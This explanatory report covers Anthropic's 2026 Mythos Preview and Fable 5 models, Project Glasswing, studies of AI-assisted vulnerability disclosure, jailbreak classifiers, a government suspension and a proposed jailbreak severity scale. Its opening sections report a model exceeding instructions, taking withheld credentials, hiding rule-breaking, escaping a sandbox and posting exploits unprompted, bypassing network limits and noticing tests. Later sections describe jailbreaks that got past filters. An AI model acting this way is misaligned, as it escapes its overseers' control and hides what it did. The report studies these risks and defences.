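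Anthropic eventually counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation that anyone at the company was running, despite a warning to be careful. On other occasions it got hold of credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, it broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic still thinks the 24-hour review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, adding trial runs beforehand and more realistic tests.

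### The sandbox test

In a behavioural test, another AI model playing a user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox and find a way to contact the researcher in charge. Mythos Preview did both. It gained broad internet access from a system that should have been able to reach only a few approved services, and the researcher learned of this from an unexpected email.

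The model had been instructed to escape and to send the message. It then posted details of its exploit, without being asked, on several hard-to-find but technically public websites. Anthropic describes this as the model's effort to demonstrate its success. The company does not consider the incident a full escape from containment, because the sandbox was separate from the machines that held the model's weights and the model did not show that it could reach those weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

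The model was following instructions when it escaped, so the test is better evidence of its ability than of what it would do unprompted. In training, though, without being told to escape, the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that made its task easier. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, by the same method as in the sandbox test. In every case that Anthropic saw, it used the access only to finish the task. Prompts telling it to avoid this kind of behaviour didn't always work.

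According to the card, an outside tester found that the model could escape a sandbox by using known flaws and configuration mistakes, but that it found no new way out of one that was properly configured and up to date with patches. In response to the incidents during internal use, Anthropic added training tasks that penalise the model for giving itself extra access or taking destructive shortcuts. Anthropic says the final version has not shown the same severe misbehaviour, though it still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. The company also urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse.

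### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model on essentially every measure it has, but says it probably poses the greatest alignment risk of any model the company has released. In adversarial tests it went along with misuse less than half as often as Opus 4.6, and deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. Anthropic explains how both claims can be true by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice but takes clients up much harder climbs, so the clients can end up in more danger.

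The *Alignment Risk Update* that accompanied the card separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt would be to succeed despite monitoring and security. Better alignment lowers the first probability, while greater skill can raise the second and make a successful attempt more damaging. Because Mythos Preview was more reliable than earlier models, staff also gave it more freedom and checked on it less often.

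Anthropic's rating of "very low" depends partly on its ability to notice a problem in time, and it found mistakes in its own work that may have weakened that ability. In about 8% of the episodes in one stage of training, a technical error let the code that calculates rewards read the model's chain of thought. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable whatever it is doing, which would make chain-of-thought monitoring less useful. Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected Mythos Preview. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and another earlier model.

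Anthropic also found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a possible test in about 29% of the main set of transcripts from its behavioural tests, which might have made the model behave better. The company therefore gives a lot of weight to how the model behaved in its staff's everyday work. This is sensible, but everyday work contains few of the extreme situations where a dangerous tendency would matter most.

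Some critics reject the term "best-aligned". Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who compares the model to a brilliant candidate in an imperial Chinese examination. The candidate writes superb essays on Confucian ethics because he can predict what the examiner wants, so his high marks are little evidence of his values. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that Anthropic trained away warning signs without understanding what caused them. Drake Thomas, who worked on the card at Anthropic, replied that it was fairly open about how inadequate current methods would be for a superintelligent system, but he disagreed that present-day alignment is meaningless.

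Anthropic partly answers Soares. It says the new training tasks did not copy the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and gave no reward for completing the work, so the model had little incentive to misbehave more discreetly. If so, the model's better behaviour in everyday use came from something broader than memorising the right response to a few cases. This doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point that behaviour alone can't establish what goals a model has.

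Anthropic says a much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably be riskier, so safeguards have to improve faster than they have so far. In the first version of the update, dated 7 April, Anthropic wrote that it had "an achievable path" to keeping risks low. Three days later it narrowed that claim to the kinds of failure it had already seen in Mythos Preview.

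## Project Glasswing and what early access for defenders achieved

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. Through Project Glasswing, it gave many maintainers early access to the model so they could find flaws in their own software. This extended coordinated disclosure, in which a maintainer receives a private report about one flaw.

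### Who got access

The launch announcement named eleven partners besides Anthropic. Seven were large technology companies: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose the members itself. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

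Members could search for security flaws in their own software and in open-source code, which anyone can inspect and reuse and is often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million in cash to organisations that support open-source security. Most of the support was therefore for running the model, with little to pay people to deal with the flaws it found.

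In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most new members, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic again published no names, though Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* listed Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among the reported participants.

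Anthropic then began offering similar abilities to organisations outside the project. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos Preview's successor in the background. Customers get a finished result, such as a suggested patch, but cannot prompt the model directly. In October, the company moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier of its trusted access programme, which any security team can apply to join.

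### How members and Anthropic reported flaws

Anthropic asked its partners to share as much as they could of what they learned, and promised to report publicly within 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies only to flaws the company finds itself, so partners handle the flaws in their own products.

For open-source software, Anthropic sends many of the model's findings to six outside security firms. The firms reproduce each flaw and reassess its severity before the maintainer gets a private report. Anthropic publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Until then, outsiders can see a cryptographic hash of each finding but not which project it affects. They can also see its severity ratings and discovery date once the maintainer has the report.

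### The argument for a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) uses game theory to work out when giving defenders a head start helps. The players are an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first. It can release a new model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to the defender some number of weeks before the attacker. The defender and the attacker then race over one or more vulnerabilities for 48 weekly rounds.

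The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw and then write, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks to install. The attacker can also study a shipped patch to work out what it fixes. In each round that the attacker uses an exploit, the damage is proportional to the share of machines still unpatched. The lab wants to limit the damage but is worse off for every week it keeps the model from general release.

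Each step succeeds in a given week with probability *p*, which depends on the player's AI model, so it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. With the paper's estimates for Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks to have a working exploit. The defender needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks, so the patch comes out first.

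The gap in capability between attacker and defender matters more than the level they share. When Landolt and colleagues moved both from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and the defender was hardly better off. Keeping the attacker at the level of Opus 4.6 instead cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26 and reduced the defender's losses by more than a quarter.

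AI speeds up attacking more than patching because patching has more steps and a better model doesn't make users install updates faster. By the paper's estimates, Mythos Preview also brings a larger improvement in building exploits than in writing patches. On those estimates, moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview shortens the attacker's work by about 40% and the defender's by about 23%, not counting the time users take to install updates.

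Nobody can observe these weekly probabilities, so Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimate them in the roles of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. These personas based their estimates for five successive models on benchmark results and system cards. Landolt and colleagues then drew 150 sets of values for each of the four steps from one model to the next, varying them by as much as the personas had disagreed. Early access for defenders was the lab's best choice in 80 to 95% of the draws, with the highest figure for Mythos Preview.

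That percentage isn't the probability that early access works in practice. Five personas running on one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their disagreement may greatly understate the uncertainty. The game's structure also favours early access, since slowing the attacker can hardly hurt the defender and the only drawback of a delay is its cost. Landolt and colleagues had no data on that cost and ran the draws at a single assumed value, although early access for Mythos Preview stayed best across the other costs they tried. They are also cautious about the best length of the head start, which was 12 weeks with one vulnerability and 24 with two.

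The game also assumes that the attacker stays a full generation behind, which was only partly true in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about two weeks after Glasswing began. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) notes that GPT-5.5 built working exploits for 120 of the flaws in the ExploitGym benchmark, about three quarters as many as Mythos Preview and far more than Opus 4.6. The public version of GPT-5.5 restricted high-risk cyber work, so the defenders' lead depended partly on how well another company's safeguards held.

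Anthropic also had trouble restricting access to its own model. A small group from a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report that SiliconANGLE (2026) summarised two weeks later. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its outside vendors. There was no sign of an attack, but these users had apparently bypassed the vetting that was Anthropic's main protection against misuse.

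### What changed at the firms with access

The best evidence on results comes from Mosk's study, published in November 2026. Mosk compared the firms that had access with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude from all its models. The firms with access were the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk used public records of software flaws, with 176,384 entries from January 2024 to October 2026 in the main international catalogue and 720 more that appear only in China's national database.

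The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group's disclosures changed from the six months before access to the six months after. It assumes that without Glasswing both groups' disclosures would have grown by the same percentage. As a check, Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

Firms with access disclosed about 120% more vulnerabilities than this comparison predicted. They had averaged 29 a month each, so the estimate amounts to roughly 36 extra per firm a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. The typical delay between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not clearing out old reports.

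Faster discovery did not visibly slow repairs. Mosk examined flaws reported to software companies by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers. Glasswing firms fixed these about as quickly as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The companies and groups that package Linux for users also kept up. But these figures cover only flaws that have been fixed and disclosed. Partners told Anthropic that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all thirteen firms. A large backlog of unfixed flaws could therefore have built up inside the companies without appearing in this data.

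Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers, many of whom earn money by reporting flaws to software companies. Researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Researchers were no more likely to stop working. But for the 981 people who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, the drop was only about one flaw per person every two years, and part of it may continue a trend that began before the launch.

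The results on attacks are less clear. Of the flaws that Glasswing firms disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. The share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, because the firms were disclosing many more flaws that nobody was attacking.

Mosk writes in the abstract that frontier AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". This is literally true, but it doesn't show that Glasswing prevented any attacks, as Mosk says in the body of the paper. Before the launch, hackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used that summer, so any reduction in attacks would take time to appear. The data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate increase or decrease.

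### What the comparison with Chinese firms can establish

The Chinese firms are a useful comparison because none of them could join at any point and they make many of the same kinds of product. But they are much smaller, and five companies, mostly makers of routers and other network equipment, account for about two thirds of their vulnerabilities. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what anyone may share abroad, although Mosk found no sign that disclosure practices changed around the launch. Mosk's abstract also mentions Russian firms, but the nine in the data add only 10 vulnerabilities, too few to show much about Russia.

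A more serious difficulty is that Chinese firms couldn't use any of the leading American models, including Mythos Preview, and the best Chinese models were well behind. Mosk adjusted for access to Opus 4.6, released in February, and the effect remained. That adjustment doesn't account for GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as Glasswing.

Comparing the Glasswing firms with 26 large companies outside China avoids this problem, because those companies could use the same public models. The estimated effect drops to about 40% and is only marginally significant. This estimate may be too low, because the comparison stops in May, when the effect was still growing, and because some of the 26 could have been among the unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted to the project in April.

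Only about a third of the extra reports came from the firms' own security teams. These teams went from publishing about 4 flaws a month each to 32, which is strong evidence that they had a better tool. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024, and Mosk says that no outside researcher had Mythos Preview. Public AI tools or the publicity around Glasswing might have brought the newcomers in. The model probably helped its users find many more serious flaws, but 120% is probably too high an estimate of what the model alone added.

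### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic's own figures show a large backlog in open-source software. The May column below combines its progress report with a snapshot of its public dashboard that Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The later figures come from Anthropic (2026) and also count flaws found by the company's other models.

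| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed that 94% were real. Checking is slow, and Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws are still waiting to be reported. It has sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this independent check, sometimes at their request. This gets the reports out sooner but leaves the maintainers to weed out the mistakes.

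In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported. Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about how few flaws had been fixed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that the company was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. That claim is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's results. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

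Anthropic had already addressed the point about patches when Schneier raised it. It said that most reports were recent, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that the system was already overloaded. By November, the first explanation mostly no longer applied. Even if all 629 known patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, maintainers would have fixed only about two fifths of those flaws in more than five months. Anthropic later found that many reports were duplicates and stopped counting them, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), but this and other problems with the counts can't fully explain so large a gap.

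Delayed reporting also wastes work. The security company VulnCheck counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and expected such cases to become more common as unreported findings aged.

Companies have an easier time fixing flaws in their own code. In three weeks, users of Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to staffing, because open-source reports usually go to volunteers. This fits Mosk's finding that large firms kept up their pace of repairs. A head start helps most when an organisation already has people to write, test and ship patches. Anthropic has tried to help the others by partnering with a foundation that supports maintainers and, in August, by setting up a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund pays in credits, which may help automate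 some of the work but don't add maintainers.

### Who had to wait

Anthropic's choice of members gave some companies a valuable tool months before others. All the launch partners are headquartered in the United States. They include the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose rivals had no guarantee of access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

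The main defence is that the partners' software runs almost everywhere. A patch for Windows or Linux protects any hospital that installs it, even one that has never heard of Glasswing. This is a good reason to start with the largest suppliers, but the programme does less for a company whose own product no participant examines. Outside researchers who moved to other companies' code may have helped such companies, though probably only a little, judging by Mosk's figures.

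Anthropic also responded by widening access in stages, and said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By the autumn, security teams could apply for Mythos-class abilities instead of waiting for an invitation, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest version as available to vetted defenders. Widening access faster would have been risky too, because every new member brings staff and contractors who might let somebody else in. The unauthorised use in April is a fair argument for caution, although it happened when membership was still small.

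The objection is harder to answer when it concerns countries. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control set by a company instead of a government, and says it leaves excluded countries with more unrepaired software. Anthropic would probably not regard this as an accident. Its launch announcement said that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, and its terms already excluded Chinese-controlled companies before Mythos Preview existed. But flaws in Chinese routers can also hurt people elsewhere, since criminals take over large numbers of such devices to use in attacks.

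Allied countries have a different worry, that they could lose access to frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that this access is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the country where a model is made can withdraw it within days, even from its allies. They don't consider the danger immediate, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings, but they expect it to grow as models become more capable.

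At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body involving both companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run work on this scale. In August, Anthropic was still running Glasswing itself and was expanding the membership in collaboration with the US government.

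## Claude Fable 5, released behind filters, withdrawn and restored

On 9 June 2026, two months after limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected cyber defenders, Anthropic released a comparable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters meant to block access to its hacking abilities. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either one, and Anthropic shut both down for every customer. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after adding another filter.

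### One model in two forms

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic made the public release less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

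Anthropic wanted to sell the model's other abilities. In its launch announcement, Anthropic cites an early test by the payments company Stripe, in which Fable 5 made a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day. A team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. Such work rarely involves building an exploit, so most customers would lose little if filters could separate ordinary programming from hacking. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for either version, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

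The filters deal only with misuse. Anthropic's automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Fable 5, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model.

### How the classifiers sort requests

Fable 5's safety classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When they detect one of these subjects, they stop Fable 5 from answering and pass the request to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic considers this much better for the user than a flat refusal.

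Much cybersecurity work is dual use, meaning that it can help both attackers and defenders. In early July, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains the classifiers to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-ins to test security, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
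| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false positives |

Prohibited requests help attackers far more than they help defenders. Defenders regularly use some of the techniques involved, such as evading security software, but Anthropic blocks them anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do a lot of damage. In the high-risk category, a hired security tester's request can look just like a criminal's, so Fable 5 blocks both.

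Searching for vulnerabilities falls into two of these categories. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can also find, since defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds and fixes them. It wants to block searches for very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. The boundary between the two shifts whenever a competitor releases a better model, and it is hard to apply because a request to check a program looks the same whether the flaw is simple or subtle.

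Anthropic deals with this uncertainty through what it calls a safety margin, which means blocking some benign requests as well as harmful ones. If a classifier blocked only the requests it rated as harmful, a harmful request would get through whenever the classifier slightly underrated its harm. With the margin, a request has to look very clearly safe before Fable 5 will answer, so a harmful request gets through only if the classifier makes a much larger error. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

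The safeguards block many requests that Anthropic itself believes are harmless. At launch, the company reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to block, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also averages over all kinds of users, many of whom never do security work, so a programmer who works on login systems could be interrupted far more often. Biologists were affected more, since Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, many users had complained within three days that the safeguards were too broad.

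Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. To find these patterns, it keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who reach the models through other companies' cloud services. An attacker can split a job into many requests that look harmless separately, and staff can only notice this if they still have the records. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It acknowledges the policy has hurt it with customers.

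### What testers found before the launch

Anthropic ran its cyber tests with the classifiers on and the fallback to Opus 4.8 off, and Fable 5 made no progress on any of them. Those tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers, so Anthropic had outsiders try. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays people for the faults they find, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

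UK AISI did better, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic describes as a brief initial testing window. This is the most worrying of the results, because a determined attacker could spend much longer. Anthropic had conceded at launch that it probably can't rule out universal jailbreaks. It hopes to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can detect one before anyone uses it on a large scale.

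Anthropic judged these safeguards robust enough for a general release. But as with its April decision to withhold Mythos Preview, its announcement gave no standard set in advance, so outsiders could not tell from the published test results what result would have delayed the launch.

### The directive of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which belongs to Project Glasswing and also sells access to Anthropic's models, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and news outlets reported that Amazon had spoken to the White House. It is unclear from Anthropic's posts about the affair whether Amazon told Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure calls for.

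At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, an order restricting foreigners' access to a technology. It took effect immediately and covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

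The directive cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, and complained that the officials had given it only verbal evidence. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig also relies on Anthropic to describe the concern, so much of the public account of the government's reasons comes from the company subject to the directive.

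A jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't fully explain the order. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already worked without the cyber filters, and its ban on foreign nationals would not have stopped an American criminal from using the same jailbreak. Both provisions would make more sense if officials were worried about foreigners having a model with these abilities at all, but Anthropic's account doesn't settle whether they were.

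Anthropic complied and called the order a misunderstanding. It objected that one narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases. The company does want the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

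### Whether the bypass was serious

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by how far they get past the classifiers:

- A minor jailbreak unblocks something inside the safety margin, or occasionally something ambiguous, and is very unlikely to help an attacker.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour. Its severity is typically low to moderate, because the attacker can't do much else with it.
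- A universal jailbreak unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.

At the end of June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor, including Amazon's, and knew of no universal one.

To support this, the company tried to reproduce the results in Amazon's report with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models the company lists, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. An attacker could therefore have obtained these particular results without Fable 5.

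This is good evidence that the reported outputs did little harm, but weaker evidence about the method, which might have produced more on harder software. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to a Mythos-level model, but it doesn't say how it prompted the weaker models or how much help it gave them. Such help can matter a great deal, as it did when AISLE isolated the relevant code for the small models it tested.

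The demonstration of an exploit is also hard to call "minor". Anthropic had not mentioned it in its 12 June statement, which described only the discovery of simple, previously known flaws. The company classifies exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should refuse. The filter therefore seems to have failed to block something it was built to stop, even though the user gained nothing new.

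CAISI, the government's testing centre, tried both the original safeguards and the improved ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, it supports the company, because the original safeguards were in place when the government intervened. But the wording is Anthropic's and comes without figures. It also describes the safeguards as a whole, so CAISI could hold this view and still think that Amazon had found something important.

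### The new classifier and the return

Although Anthropic considered the finding minor, it worked with the government to train a classifier against it. The classifier blocks the specific technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure can't be used to predict how well the filters will block new techniques. Anthropic warned that the change would also block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, without estimating how many more.

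The fix may have done little to keep the information from users. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws, so users may get much the same answer unless that model's safeguards also stop the request. If Anthropic's finding is correct, the fix caused more interruptions for customers and added very little safety.

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The rest of Glasswing's members, including those abroad, had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

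On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Outsiders can't tell whether officials had come to agree that the finding was minor, or still thought it was serious but accepted the classifier and the promises as a remedy.

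Four weeks later, the safety nonprofit FAR.AI published an independent comparison of how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The tests took place after Anthropic added the new classifier, so they can't establish how good the filters were in June, but they suggest that Fable 5's safeguards were among the best in the industry by late July.

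### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of any agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. When it announced Fable 5's return, it said it was drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
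- **Breadth** is how many different targets or offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

Capability gain and breadth measure what the attacker gets, while the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble in practice.

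Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on a fuller draft on 3 July. In it, assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can't lower the result, but they can raise it if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, for instance when a narrow jailbreak has revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

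If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that let a model discover it would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the capability gain there would also be zero or close to it.

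Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have used for about two decades to rate software flaws. A jailbreak's score would drop as public tools improved, so somebody would have to keep reassessing it, whereas a flaw's basic CVSS score is meant to stay the same.

This moving baseline makes sense if the aim is to measure how much danger one more jailbreak adds. But a company that releases a model with weak filters can lower the scores of jailbreaks on other companies' models. If an attacker can get the same help from the weakly filtered model, the capability gain falls, and the other developers have less reason to fix jailbreaks quickly. FAR.AI's results suggest that such models exist, although they may not match everything Fable 5 could do without its filters.

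The draft also leaves open who should score jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, says that AI labs listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe they are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so less established researchers may well have a harder time. A common scale would let developers and researchers describe severity in the same terms, but a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models would still have an interest in scoring them low. The paper also says that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Anthropic added one for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it restored the model, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

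By November, the effort had expanded to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble criteria in Anthropic's draft.

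### How large a failure justifies withdrawal

Developers can use a severity score to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but someone must still decide when to suspend a model. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and officials had a report that its filters had failed but didn't yet know how badly. They had an arguable case for acting anyway, because Anthropic could restore a hosted model later, whereas nobody could recall exploits that attackers had built in the meantime. By this reasoning, a brief suspension needs much less evidence than a permanent ban.

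The same reasoning is less convincing for a suspension of nearly three weeks. On the first day, Anthropic said that other public models could find the flaws it had been shown, and CAISI could presumably have checked this quickly. Meanwhile, because of the shutdown, every defender with access to Mythos 5 lost it for two weeks, and some lost it for longer.

Withdrawing a model simply because someone bypassed its filters would be a mistake. A wide safety margin makes reports of jailbreaks more likely, because the classifiers block many harmless requests and users might find ways around any of these blocks. A developer could reduce the number of reports by narrowing the margin, but this would make its model easier to misuse. The price of a jailbreak isn't a sufficient basis for the decision either. A filter that can be broken for $300 may matter less than a small gap in a stronger filter, if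 the stronger filter protects a model that is much better at hacking.

A better test is what new abilities the bypass gives attackers, how many targets they could use them against, and whether the developer can block the bypass before many people use it. By this test, the Amazon finding did not justify a recall, at least as Anthropic describes it. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 probably would, unless Anthropic could stop it almost immediately, because it would give the public roughly the abilities that the company had reserved for Glasswing. The fallback to Opus 4.8 would be little help, because a universal jailbreak fools the classifiers that decide which requests to send there.

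For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic's proposal promises that the company will begin deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but doesn't commit it to taking the model offline. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), it decided not to publish the framework, so customers can't consult it to learn what kind of failure would lead to the withdrawal of a model they depend on.

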